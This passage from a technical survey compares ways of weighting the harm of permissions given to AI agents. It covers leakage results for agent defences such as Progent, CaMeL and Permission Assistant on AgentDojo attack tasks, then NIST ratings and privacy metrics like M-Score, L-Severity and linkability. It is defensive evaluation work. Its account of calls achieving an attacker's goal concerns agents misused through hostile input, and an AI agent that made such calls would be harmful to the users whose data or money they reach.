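| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 0.062–0.104 | 0.96 | 25 of 609 |
| Allow the required tools, with the exact arguments | 0.002 | | 0.91 | 1 of 609 |
| Refuse everything | 0.000 | | 0.00 | 0 of 609 |

The baseline in the second row gives each task exactly the tools it requires, so an evaluator who counted surplus tools would find none. Yet it leaves open more than a third of the weighted excess, because a required tool can still read the wrong file or pay the wrong person. Restricting the tools' arguments as well removes nearly all of that excess. The real defences fall between these two baselines, and even the best of them leaves open about 40 times as much excess as the exact-argument baseline.

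Leakage also measures something that the usual scores do not. Progent and AC4A differ by less than 0.009 in leakage, but agents complete 87.6% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A.

Weighting still leaves open what to count as one item. For Progent, the table counts each distinct call once. If a call is counted again at every point where Ajar offers it, Progent's leakage falls from 0.103 to 0.034, because its policy gets tighter as a task proceeds and is therefore stricter at the later offers.

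A more serious weakness is that AgentDojo's checks confirm only 2,822 of the 10,471 labels, or 27%. The checks can confirm that a call achieves an attacker's goal, or that a call that changes something belongs to a working solution, but they can't confirm anything about a read because it leaves no trace. The other labels follow from the researchers' rules about what a task needs, and the researchers concede that careful people could disagree about some of them. The benchmark doesn't confirm the harm tiers either. Sharma and colleagues call the tiers "a stated risk model and not a ground truth".

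### What happens when the weights change

Because the weights are a matter of judgement, Sharma and colleagues recalculated leakage with five other sets of weights. They compared 11 configurations: four defences and a version of Progent that never updates its policy, each with the same two models, and Auto mode with one model. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

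| Weights for H1 to H4 | Kendall's tau with the default ranking | Rank of Permission Assistant under Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 9, 27 (default) | 1.000 | 1st |
| 1, 4, 16, 64 | 0.927 | 1st |
| 1, 3, 9, 81 | 0.891 | 1st |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.818 | 4th |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.782 | 4th |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.673 | 7th |

Equal weights change the ranking most, while every scale that increases from tier to tier stays at 0.782 or above. The main reason is Permission Assistant. Under Sonnet 5, its leakage is the lowest of the 11 configurations with the default weights (8.1%) but only the seventh lowest with equal weights (20.7%). It allows many harmless calls and few dangerous ones, so its leakage rises when both count equally. Equal weights reverse the order of 9 of the 55 pairs of configurations, and 6 of those 9 involve this configuration.

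Sharma and colleagues conclude that their results depend on ordering the tiers by harm rather than on the exact weights, which is fair for the ranking as a whole. An evaluator who correctly places a transfer above a calendar read has made the most important decision, and needn't worry much about whether the transfer gets a weight of 27 or 64.

The finding is weaker than the correlations suggest, though. Auto mode and the two frozen versions of Progent take the last three places whatever the weights, which keeps tau high. Among the other eight configurations, tau is 0.64 for the scale of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 0.43 for equal weights. First place also depends on the weights, with Permission Assistant leading on the three steepest scales and CaMeL on the others. Even on the steepest scale, the highest weight is only 81 times the lowest, so the test can't show what would happen if some harms were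 thousands of times worse than others.

Many of the differences may be due to chance. The intervals in the earlier table come from drawing 97 tasks at random, with replacement, 2,000 times and recalculating leakage for each draw. Among the four defences that ran with both models, all eight intervals overlap, even those for the lowest result (Permission Assistant under Sonnet 5) and the highest (Progent under the smaller Haiku 4.5). This doesn't prove that the defences are equally good, because they all faced the same tasks and an interval for the difference between two of them could be narrower. But a defence can also change places with its neighbour when the researchers repeat the same test. In three identical runs, AC4A's leakage was 0.111, 0.136 and 0.096. The evidence that Auto mode leaks more than the other defences is strong, but the order of the rest is uncertain with any set of weights.

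### Weighted averages

Ajar multiplies the weight by three at each tier. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses an average instead. Muruaga's system for controlling agents gives each resource a score from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope depends on how many users or systems an effect would reach. Irreversibility is how difficult the effect would be to undo within the time the organisation allows for recovery, and sensitivity comes from the organisation's classification of its data. The weights are defaults that a company can change. Muruaga offers these illustrations:

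| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| A shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| A customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| A production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The ranking is plausible, but the gaps between the scores are hard to accept. A production database scores only 6.3 times as much as a calendar entry. Muruaga's system has a cumulative budget for the harm an agent could do in a session, and with these scores, seven calendar entries (0.98) would use up more of that budget than the production database.

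Averaging causes this problem. If evaluators grade each factor in tenths, as in these examples, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the highest is 1, so no resource can count for more than 50 times another unless the other scores zero. If every factor is at least 0.1, the limit is 10 times. Finer grades would help in principle, but a resource scores 0.001 or less only if its scope and irreversibility are each at most 0.0025 and its sensitivity is at most 0.005. A grade of even 0.1 on any one factor rules out a score that low. At the top of the scale, a system ten times as important as the production database could score at most 1, which is 14% more than the database's score.

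Averaging the factors also understates how much reversibility reduces harm. Suppose a company adds a way to restore its production database, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident, and irreversibility falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The score drops only from 0.88 to 0.56, even though the company can now recover from the worst outcome mostly by pressing a button. Multiplying the factors would cut the score ninefold, but then any factor of zero would make the whole score zero.

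### The high-water mark

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) requires US federal agencies to rate the potential impact of a security breach as low, moderate or high, without any arithmetic. Low means a "limited" adverse effect, moderate a "serious" one, and high a "severe or catastrophic" one. Agencies separately rate the impact of disclosing information (confidentiality), altering or destroying it (integrity), and making it unavailable (availability). Public information on a website might have no confidentiality rating but a moderate integrity rating, since everyone may read it but nobody should be able to falsify it.

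A system that holds several types of information gets the highest rating among them for each of the three objectives, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In one of its examples, a power plant's control system holds both sensor readings and routine administrative information. The administrative information has a low rating for all three objectives, but false or missing sensor readings could have a high impact, so the system gets a high rating for integrity and availability. No amount of additional administrative information would change these ratings.

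The three rules can be compared by how many minor items it takes to outweigh a grave one:

| Rule | Minor item | Grave item | Minor items needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajar's tiers | Needless read (1) | Irreversible transfer (27) | 28 |
| Muruaga's average | Calendar entry (0.14) | Production database (0.88) | 7 |
| High-water mark | Low impact | High impact | No number is enough |

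Suppose an evaluator borrows Ajar's weights and adds them up. Agent A can read 5,000 help pages, each with a weight of 1, so its total is 5,000. Agent B has three permissions to read and one to send external email, so its total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 27 = 30. The weighted total still rates A as far more dangerous than B. (Ajar avoids this problem because it only compares defences on the same set of calls.) Muruaga's scores have the same problem. B's four permissions can't total more than 4, so each help page would have to score less than 0.0008 for B to come out worse. The evaluator could give public pages a weight of zero, and perhaps should, but the problem would return with 5,000 internal pages of slight value to a competitor.

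Under the high-water mark, B ranks above A as long as someone rates the disclosure of staff health data above that of help pages. The rule fails when agents can read different amounts of the same kind of data. An agent that can read one employee's health record gets the same rating as an agent that can read 600, or 600,000, unless someone puts the larger collection in a higher category. The rule also has only three levels. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a control from NIST's catalogue, lets organisations subdivide them, but this doesn't make the rule sensitive to quantity.

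Geometric tiers lie between the two extremes. With a ratio of 1 between tiers, the total is a plain count. As the ratio grows, the highest tier matters more, and once the ratio exceeds the number of items any agent can reach, no collection of lesser items can outweigh a single item from a higher tier. Unlike the high-water mark, the total still distinguishes one grave item from a hundred. With a ratio of 10, four tiers cover a thousandfold difference. An evaluator therefore has to choose a ratio that suits both the spread of harms and the number of items, and a ratio of 3 is too small for agents as different as A and B.

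### Whether weights are too subjective

An obvious weakness of harm weights is that someone has to make them up. No measurement shows that an irreversible transfer is 27 times as bad as a needless read. Ajar's tiers also ignore amounts, so the attacker's transfer of 0.01 in the rent example has the same weight as one that would empty the account.

The judgements behind the tiers are easier to check than the numbers because they are mostly questions of fact, such as whether an email can be recalled or whether a payment goes to someone outside the company. Some are harder to settle. A deletion that the owner can undo for 48 hours is reversible only if somebody notices in time, but someone who wants an agent to look safe will call it reversible. Reviewers could see this and object if the tier of each permission were published, but not if they were given only a total.

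Evaluators can sometimes rank permissions without numbers. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, rank one resource above another if it is worse in either damage potential or effort and no better in the other. The same method works for reversibility, scope and sensitivity. In Muruaga's examples, the production database is worse than the calendar entry on all three, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. But external email is worse than a customer record in scope and irreversibility and better in sensitivity, so the method can't rank them. Muruaga's weights put email first, by 0.78 to 0.72, while equal weights would put the customer record first, by 0.77 to 0.73. A company that must choose between the two has to decide for itself how much it cares about sensitivity, because a formula's result depends on that decision.

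Expert judgment and incident records can make the weights less arbitrary. For a related score, which determines when an agent needs human approval, Muruaga suggests asking experts to rank actions and then finding weights that reproduce their ranking with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.8. Organisations with records of past incidents could estimate weights from those, and could set the approval threshold by testing how many harmful actions it lets through and how many approval requests it generates. For the attack-surface metric, Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. Surveys can show that experts agree, but experts can share a mistake about how harmful something is. Incident records are better evidence where they exist, although they will contain few of the rare disasters that matter most.

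The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any single weighted total, especially when two agents have similar scores. It is a much weaker reason to go back to counting, since weighting every permission equally is also a choice. Reporting results under several sets of weights, as Sharma and colleagues do, at least shows readers which conclusions depend on the weights.

### Whose harm the weights record

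Even perfectly calibrated weights would have to measure harm to a particular person or organization. Stealing an unreleased product design would harm the company that owns it, but might harm nobody else. An employee could lose a job or a friendship if a health survey were disclosed, even if the disclosure did the company very little harm.

Ajar takes the viewpoint of the person using the agent. It gives more weight to actions that affect third parties, but it treats reading data as affecting only the user, even when the data is about other people. Agent B's access to the health answers of 600 colleagues would therefore weigh as much as checking one's own bank balance. Muruaga includes sensitivity, but takes it from the organisation's classification, and derives the limit on an agent's total from the organisation's business impact analysis.

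NIST's ratings cover harm to individuals as well as to an organisation's operations and assets, and a footnote mentions loss of the privacy to which people are legally entitled. But NIST describes high impact on individuals in terms of loss of life or serious life-threatening injuries. A leak that humiliated hundreds of employees but injured none would fit the description of moderate impact, unless it also severely damaged the organisation.

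An evaluator can give each permission two weights, one for the organisation and one for the people in the data, and report them separately. This would prevent a small harm to the company from concealing a large harm to its staff. It would also show where their priorities differ, since the company may want to protect its designs first, while employees may want to protect their health records first. Whether Agent B's survey deserves a low weight on both counts depends on how easily someone could work out who gave which answers, which a hurried reviewer might overlook because the survey contains no names.

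## How disclosure-risk metrics combine sensitivity, identifiability and quantity

Removing names from a table protects the people in it only if nobody can work out who they are from the other columns. Privacy researchers therefore judge exposed data by its sensitivity, its quantity and its identifiability, meaning how easily someone can tell whom it describes. *Data Leakage Quantification* (Vavilis, Petković and Zannone, 2014) illustrates all three with alerts from a hospital's monitoring software. In one alert, a doctor retrieved the names and addresses of 10,000 patients. In another, a doctor retrieved the names and diseases of 200 patients after working hours. In the last, a heart disease researcher retrieved the sex, age and treatment of 500 HIV patients, without their names.

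Vavilis and colleagues consider the 200 diagnoses more severe than the 500 HIV records because the diagnoses come with names, whereas a count of records would rank the HIV records higher. The researchers also consider a disease more sensitive than an address, so 200 diagnoses could be worse than 10,000 addresses. To compare the two, an evaluator needs a rule for weighing sensitivity against quantity.

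### Records that look alike

The survey that Agent B can read contains each person's office, job title and age band. These are quasi-identifiers, attributes that name nobody alone but can single a person out together. An equivalence class is a set of records that have the same values for all quasi-identifiers. Eng (2020), in *tkl-Score*, explains the standard measures with a table of invented patients, which includes these four:

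| Patient | Job | City | Gender | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | Edmonton | Male | HIV |
| 2 | Lawyer | Edmonton | Male | Hypertension |
| 3 | Lawyer | Edmonton | Female | Flu |
| 4 | Lawyer | Edmonton | Female | Flu |

Job, city and gender are the quasi-identifiers here, so the two men form one equivalence class and the two women another. A table is *k-anonymous* if every equivalence class contains at least k records, so this one is 2-anonymous. Someone who knows that a certain man is a lawyer in Edmonton can narrow the search to two records but no further. Eng's full table has seven patients, one of whom is the only male lawyer in Calgary, so it is only 1-anonymous. Anyone who recognises him can see that he has H1N1 and takes Tamiflu.

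The calculation of k doesn't use the disease column, so the man with HIV and the women with flu get the same result, although disclosing an HIV infection would usually do far more damage. k also doesn't reflect that an acquaintance of either woman can learn her illness without knowing which record is hers, because both women have flu. Researchers call this attribute disclosure, and they call finding the right record identity disclosure.

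A table is *l-diverse* if every equivalence class contains at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. The men's records contain two different diseases and the women's contain only one, so the table is 1-diverse. This measure detects the problem with the women's records, but it also rates them as less protected than the men's, even though they reveal only that the women have flu.

*t-closeness* compares the mix of values in each class with the mix in the whole table. For categories such as diseases, the distance between the two is

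distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of the class with disease i and qᵢ is the share of the whole table. The table has t-closeness if no class is further than t from the whole. In this example, a quarter of the patients have HIV, a quarter have hypertension and half have flu. Among the men, the shares are a half, a half and zero, which gives a distance of ½(¼ + ¼ + ½) = 0.5. Among the women, they are zero, zero and one, and the distance is again 0.5. The HIV record and the flu records come out the same once more.

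None of these measures accounts for how bad a disclosure would be, and none increases with the amount of data. If the same pattern of four patients appeared in a million cities, the table would still be 2-anonymous and 1-diverse, with a distance of 0.5.

### M-Score

Harel, Shabtai and colleagues (2012), in *M-Score*, proposed a measure that adds the missing elements, after introducing it in *M-score* (2010). They wanted to know how much damage insiders could do with data they have permission to see, which is close to the question about agents. The calculation has five steps:

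1. Give each sensitive value a weight from 0 to 1, and add up the weights in each exposed record.
2. If a record's sum is above 1, reduce it to 1.
3. Divide the result by the number of records in that record's equivalence class.
4. Take the largest of these record scores.
5. Multiply it by n^(1/x), where n is the number of exposed records and x is a number of at least 1 that the evaluator chooses.

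As a formula, with k(r) for the size of record r's equivalence class:

M-Score = n^(1/x) × maxᵣ [ min(1, Σ weights in r) / k(r) ]

Eng applies this to the four patients. Their records also contain a medication, an age and an initial diagnosis, all of which have weights. For example, HIV has a weight of 1 and flu has a weight of 0.1.

| Patient | Sum of weights | After the cap | Class size | Record score |
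|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (HIV) | 2.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 (hypertension) | 1.90 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 (flu) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 (flu) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.32 |

The highest record score is 0.5. With x = 1, the M-Score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With x = 2, it is √4 × 0.5 = 1. As x grows without limit, n^(1/x) approaches 1 and the M-Score approaches 0.5, the score of the highest-scoring record. Raising x therefore reduces the effect of the number of records on the M-Score.

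Agent B's survey covers 600 people. Suppose the most sensitive set of answers has a total weight of 0.8, and at least one person who gave those answers is the only one with their combination of office, job title and age band. That person's equivalence class has one member, so the highest record score is 0.8/1 = 0.8. The table shows the M-Score for three choices of x. The last column shows how many exposed records scoring 0.01 each would equal one record scoring 1.

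| x | Eng's four patients | Agent B's survey | Minor records needed to equal a grave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 480 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | about 19.6 | 10,000 |
| Without limit | 0.5 | 0.8 | No number is enough |

Agent A's help pages contain nothing sensitive, so they score 0 whether there are 5,000 or 5 million of them. M-Score therefore puts the two agents in the right order for any x, based on the survey alone. This is because the pages have a weight of zero, which an evaluator could also have given them in a weighted sum.

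As x grows without limit, M-Score comes to work like the high-water mark that NIST uses for federal systems. Intermediate values of x offer a compromise, but Eng points out that choosing one is arbitrary. The choice can change a ranking. If another agent can read ten named HIV diagnoses that score 1 each, the survey has the higher M-Score when x is below about 18, and the diagnoses do when x is above it. An evaluator who thinks disclosing ten people's HIV diagnoses is worse than disclosing 600 people's less sensitive answers would have to set x so high that the number of records hardly counts.

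### Dependence on the worst record

M-Score counts every exposed record as if it were as bad as the worst. Eng gives the example of a table with 100 records, 99 scoring 0.0001 and one scoring 1. If someone releases ten of these records, including the bad one, then with x = 1 the M-Score is 10 for the release and 100 for the whole table, so the release appears to involve a tenth of the potential harm. Adding up the record scores instead gives 1.0009 out of 1.0099, or 99%.

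This makes M-Score unsuitable for a single list of everything an agent can read. If the 5,000 help pages were listed with the survey, the score with x = 1 would rise from 480 to 5,600 × 0.8 = 4,480, although nobody could do any more damage. An evaluator has to score each table separately and then combine the results some other way.

The cap also hides differences. Vavilis and colleagues compare four leaks of four patient records each, all with the same M-Score at x = 1. They weight medication by how much it reveals, giving antiretroviral drugs, which treat HIV, a weight of 1 and vitamins a weight of 0.1. HIV itself also has a weight of 1, so a patient with HIV has a sum of 2 if they take antiretrovirals and 1.1 if they take vitamins, but the cap reduces both to 1.

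Their alternative, L-Severity, has no cap and adds up the record scores instead of taking the largest:

L-Severity = Σᵣ [ (Σ weights in r) / k(r) ]

Both scores in the table below assume equivalence classes of two.

| Four leaked records | M-Score | L-Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly serious diseases, with general medication | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Mostly serious diseases, with specialised medication | 2.00 | 2.90 |
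| One HIV patient and three with flu or migraine, with general medication | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| One HIV patient and three with H1N1 or flu, with more revealing medication | 2.00 | 2.10 |

(Vavilis and colleagues print 2.05 for the first leak, but their weights give 1.70. The order is the same either way.)

In a test on ten simulated leaks from a hospital database, security experts rated each leak as low, medium or high, and L-Severity agreed with them fully in seven cases and partly in two. In the remaining case, L-Severity rated the leak medium because only a few records had leaked, while the experts rated it high because those records were so sensitive. Ten leaks are too few to establish much, but the disagreement suggests that adding up records can underrate a small leak of very damaging information.

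L-Severity also understates the harm when everyone in an equivalence class has the same secret. Suppose a whole table leaks and every record has a total weight of w. A class of k people then contributes k × w/k = w, regardless of its size, so the total is w times the number of classes. Fifty male lawyers with HIV in one city count the same as one, although anybody who knows any of the fifty can learn that he has HIV. If the 600 people in Agent B's survey fell into 200 classes and all had answers with a weight of 0.8, the survey would score 160 rather than 480.

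### Attribute disclosure

Eng's own measure, tkl-Score, tries to include what people can learn without finding the right record. It replaces the class size with a number based on l-diversity, and adds the t-closeness distance to the weights:

Record score = (t + Σ weights) / l

tkl-Score then adds the scores of all exposed records, as L-Severity does. In one example, six lawyers are divided into equivalence classes of two. One lawyer with HIV shares a class with someone who has flu, while two others with HIV share a class with each other. M-Score and L-Severity give each of the three a score of 0.109 because their classes are the same size. tkl-Score gives 0.193 to the one paired with the flu patient and 0.552 to each of the other two. This is a clear improvement, because a class of two doesn't hide a patient's disease when both members have it.

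However, adding t to the weights can outweigh differences in sensitivity. In another of Eng's six-person examples, a flu patient scores 0.277 and an HIV patient scores 0.276. Each is in a class of two people with different diagnoses, and HIV has four times the weight of flu. The flu patient still scores higher because flu occurs in only one class and HIV in two, which makes the flu patient's diagnosis easier to infer. A measure that ranks flu above HIV for this reason loses much of the benefit of sensitivity weights, though Eng regards the distinction as useful.

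tkl-Score also becomes less discriminating as a table gains sensitive columns. Eng calculates l by assuming that an attacker already knows all the sensitive attributes except one. With four such columns, l is 1 for every patient in the seven-person table, so dividing by it has no effect.

### Where the sensitivity weights come from

All of these scores need weights for the data, just as the schemes for agents' actions need weights for tool calls. Harel and colleagues say that one of the main challenges is getting the knowledge needed to set these weights from experts. According to Eng, they favour having an expert compare values in pairs and say which is more sensitive and by how much. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of values, from 45 for ten values to 4,950 for 100.

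Another drawback of the method is that the values in a column share a fixed total weight. If an expert lists five equally sensitive medications, each gets a fifth of the medication column's weight, but if the expert lists ten, each gets a tenth. Splitting "antibiotics" into several specific drugs could therefore lower the weight of an antiretroviral, much as reorganising folders changes a reach count. Eng avoids this by having experts label individual values directly, on a scale from unrestricted to very restricted.

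Vavilis and colleagues arrange the data in a hierarchy so that experts don't have to weight every item. An expert might give medication in general a weight of 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and every medication without its own weight inherits 40. They also account for what one fact reveals about another. In their model, the probability that a patient on antiretrovirals has HIV is 0.9, and HIV has a weight of 100, so the drug gets a weight of at least 90. Paracetamol has weaker links to HIV and flu, so the same calculation gives only 34, and it keeps the inherited 40.

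This is useful for agents, since an agent that can read the pharmacy's orders may learn nearly as much as one that can read diagnoses. But Eng objects that the probabilities are hard to justify, and that the calculation becomes circular when two facts each reveal the other. Vavilis and colleagues mention a way to handle this circularity but don't give the details.

### Documents, servers and users

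Most companies also keep sensitive information in emails and documents, which have no columns to weight. In *TM-Score*, Vartanian and Shabtai (2014) extended the idea to text. Their score estimates the damage an insider could do after seeing more and more documents, and they tested it on emails from the energy company Enron.

TM-Score adds what an insider learns from a document today to what they learned last month. According to *Misuseablity Analysis for IT Infrastructure* (Shabtai and Elovici, 2014), the main difficulty is identifying what is new in each document. An agent may find the same contract as an email attachment, in a shared folder and in a chat, and a reach count or a simple sum of weights would count it three times. Of the measures discussed here, only TM-Score is designed to deal with this overlap. It also scores what an insider has already seen, whereas the reachable set covers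 everything they could see.

Shabtai and Elovici also propose scores for whole systems, including servers, routers, laptops and the people who use them. Each score combines several measured properties with constants that a security officer sets or software derives. A server's score could depend on the services it provides, its number of users and its known vulnerabilities. Like the attack-surface metric, these scores mix the likelihood of an attack with its consequences. The definitions are also partly circular, because a server's score depends on the scores of connected computers, those scores depend on the computers' users, and the users' scores depend on the systems they access.

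Shabtai and Elovici suggest drawing the organisation's systems as a graph and looking for closely connected groups with high scores, which would be valuable for agents. A group can deserve extra protection even if none of its members has the highest score. But the poster is only a proposal, and the researchers left building and testing it for later.

M-Score also works poorly for data that isn't personal. Under Eng's definition, if a table has no quasi-identifiers, the class size is the number of exposed records, so a thousand secret product designs with a weight of 1 each would have record scores of 0.001. With x = 1, their M-Score is 1, the same as for a single design. With x = 2, it falls to about 0.03, so an agent that can read all the designs appears much safer than an agent that can read one. An evaluator should use a different measure for trade secrets. M-Score also has no way to include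 permissions to change or send things.

### What a leak is worth to an attacker

The field of quantitative information flow measures how much someone can learn about secret data by observing a system. Many of its measures count the bits of information that leak. Vavilis and colleagues object that this ignores what the information means, since a bit about somebody's HIV status counts the same as a bit about their favourite colour.

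*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) defines g-leakage, which measures a leak by how much it benefits an attacker. A gain function, g(w, s), gives the attacker's benefit from a guess or action w when the secret is s. The attacker chooses the action with the highest expected gain before the leak, and chooses again after it. The leakage is the increase in expected gain, expressed as the logarithm of the ratio of the gain expected after the leak to the gain expected before it.

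Suppose a blackmailer thinks that an employee is equally likely to have HIV, hypertension, flu or migraine. Threatening to reveal an HIV infection is worth 1 to the blackmailer if the employee has HIV and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 because it avoids the risk of arrest. Before any leak, the threat is worth 0.25 on average, so the blackmailer does nothing.

If a leak reveals whether the employee has HIV, the blackmailer makes a threat in the quarter of cases where the answer is yes. The expected gain rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. If a leak instead reveals whether the employee has flu, the probability of HIV is at most one third afterwards. A threat is still worth less than 0.4, so the blackmailer does nothing, as before, and the expected gain stays the same. Both leaks contain 0.81 bits of information, but only the HIV leak helps this attacker.

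Gain functions can also represent an attacker who benefits from guessing part of a secret, or who has several tries. This helps interpret M-Score's division by class size. If two people share the same quasi-identifiers, an attacker with one guess has a 50% chance of choosing the right one, so halving the score is reasonable. But an attacker who can contact both is certain to reach the right person. An agent that can send email could contact everyone in a class of 20 almost as easily as one person, so dividing by 20 would greatly understate the potential harm.

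But a ratio doesn't show how much is at stake. The HIV leak multiplies the blackmailer's expected gain by 1.375 whether a successful threat brings in £1,000 or £1 million. The difference in expected gain is a better guide to potential harm than the ratio, but it still measures what the attacker gains rather than what the victim loses. An employee could lose a career over information that would earn a blackmailer £500.

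The evaluator must also decide which attackers to consider. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the approach to attackers trying to guess an unknown variable, so the evaluator does not have to specify which secret they want. The evaluator still needs a gain function to define the value of a successful guess.

### NIST's factors for personal data

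NIST's 2010 *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* applies the agency's low, moderate and high ratings to the disclosure of personal data. It suggests six factors for choosing a rating: how easily the data identifies people, how many people it covers, how sensitive the fields are, the context of use, any legal or other obligation to protect the data, and who can access it and where.

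Context of use is the factor the numerical scores most clearly lack. NIST gives the example of three lists with the same fields, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. A list of newsletter subscribers would probably merit a low rating, a list of people who have applied for retirement benefits a moderate one, and a list of undercover police officers a high one. An M-Score that took its weights only from the field names would give all three lists the same score if they were equally long. An evaluator could correct this by weighting membership of each list separately, but would first have to notice that membership itself reveals something about a person.

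NIST also lets an organisation raise the rating for a particularly large dataset, because a breach of 25 million records can do more harm than one of 25. But the organisation should not lower the rating just because a dataset is small. NOAA's *PIA Training Handout*, from the US agency for weather and oceans, includes the same rule. Following it would have prevented the disagreement between L-Severity and the security experts, who gave a high rating to a leak of only a few records.

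The guide is more specific about harm to individuals than the general standard for federal systems. It lists public humiliation and discrimination as moderate harms, and the potential loss of a livelihood as a high one. The rating of Agent B's survey would depend on whether somebody could lose a job because of the answers. NIST says that organisations should consider the factors together and that one can override another, so the rating is a judgement. Two organisations could rate the same data differently, but each would have to give reasons that others could examine.

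### The table that supplies the names

M-Score's division by class size reflects how far the quasi-identifiers narrow down whose record it is. Linking even a unique record to a name still requires another table that contains both the quasi-identifiers and the names. M-Score assumes that such a "lookup table" exists outside the exposed data. Evaluators rarely have a table of the whole population, so in practice they count class sizes in the table the exposed records came from.

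This works well for Agent B's survey because it covers all 600 staff. If only 60 had answered, a person whose combination of office, job title and age band was unique among the respondents might share it with several colleagues who had not answered. The M-Score would then overstate how easily an outsider could identify that person, unless the outsider knew who had taken part.

The more serious problem is that Agent B can read the lookup table itself, a staff directory that lists names with offices, job titles and birth dates, which reveal the age bands. The survey's M-Score with x = 1 is 480 whether or not the agent can read the directory. An evaluator who relied on the score would therefore see no benefit in withdrawing that access, even though doing so would remove the agent's most convenient way to match names to survey answers.

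NIST, unlike M-Score, distinguishes between *linked* and *linkable* data. Data is linked if a second source that could identify people is on the same system or a closely related one, without controls that effectively separate them. It is linkable if the second source is more remote, such as in an unrelated system or in public records. One of NIST's examples is a log of visits to an organisation's internal website, which contains network addresses but no names. A related system records which user had which address, so the few administrators with access to both logs can identify the visitors. NIST still gives the log a low rating because the visits would reveal little that was embarrassing. Agent B's survey is much more sensitive. Even if the company keeps the survey and the directory on separate systems, letting one agent read both largely removes that protection.

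## Permissions that do harm only in combination

An evaluator who scores Agent B's permissions one at a time will probably give both the survey and the directory low weights. But the two together reveal the health answers of every employee whose combination of office, job title and age band is unique.

### Why no set of weights fits

Suppose misusing the survey alone would do 5 units of damage, misusing the directory alone would do 2, and misusing both together would do 107. With weights of 5 and 2, an agent that can read both tables scores 7 instead of 107. Raising the survey's weight to 105 corrects that score, but then an agent that can read only the survey scores 105 instead of 5. Splitting the extra 100 equally gives weights of 55 and 52, which overrate any agent that can read only one table.

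A sum also hides the most obvious remedy, which is to give the survey to one agent and the directory to another. The scores of the two agents add up to exactly what a single agent with both tables would have scored, so the company appears to have gained nothing. (It does gain something, provided the agents can't pass on to each other what they read.)

Duplicate access makes the sum too high. If Agent B could also read a backup copy of the survey, the sum would rise by another 5, and removing access to the copy would lower the score without protecting anybody.

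### Singling out, linkability and inference

The usual vocabulary for these risks comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Working Party was the EU's advisory body on data protection, and it asked whether someone with an anonymised dataset could still do any of the following:

- **Singling out** means isolating the records that identify an individual. If only one payroll manager over 60 works in the Leeds office, that person's survey answers stand out even to a reader who doesn't know the name.
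- **Linkability** is the ability to connect at least two records about the same person or group, in one database or in two. Matching the payroll manager's survey answers to a directory entry is an example.
- **Inference** means deducing one attribute from others with significant probability. The attribute disclosure described earlier is an example.

An attacker may be able to link records without singling anyone out. If four employees share an office, job title and age band, someone who matches one of them to a survey record at random will be right a quarter of the time. The Working Party warns that attributing data to the wrong person may expose that person to more risk than a correct attribution would.

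An evaluator can often assess singling out, and many inferences, by looking at a single table. But linkability between two tables depends on both, so an evaluator who reviews each permission separately will miss it.

*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi et al., 2022) turned the three definitions into a tool called Anonymeter, which runs a different attack for each. Its linkability attack tries to connect records that belong to the same individual. Related tests often measure only membership inference, which establishes whether a dataset includes someone's record. Anonymeter was written for synthetic data, meaning invented records that imitate real ones, but it makes no assumption about how the data was produced. *FEST* (2025), a framework that uses the same attacks, points out that isolating a 45-year-old data scientist in a particular postal district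 doesn't necessarily reveal who it is. If an agent can read several tables, a permission-by-permission review therefore most needs to add the linkability result.

### Harmless entries and secret totals

Military databases raised a similar problem decades ago. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) describes the aggregation problem, in which releasing a limited part of a database may pose no risk, but releasing a large enough part does. Researchers discussed it alongside the inference problem, in which someone uses unclassified data to work out classified data.

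Vicky Ashby of the research organisation MITRE had examined many official classification guides, according to a summary by the computer scientist Teresa Lunt in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), the papers of a 1991 workshop. In some army systems, more than five records together were secret, but five or fewer were not. In another example, individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan behind them was classified.

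The army rule is about quantity, so a system can enforce it by counting. Participants discussed preventing users with low clearance from calculating sums and averages, limiting such calculations to five records, and raising an alarm when somebody requested too many. But some felt that the system should protect the conclusion someone could draw from the records, rather than the records themselves. A user might reach that conclusion from three well-chosen records, or miss it after seeing fifty. The cargo example is harder for the same reason, since no particular number of shipments reveals the plan.

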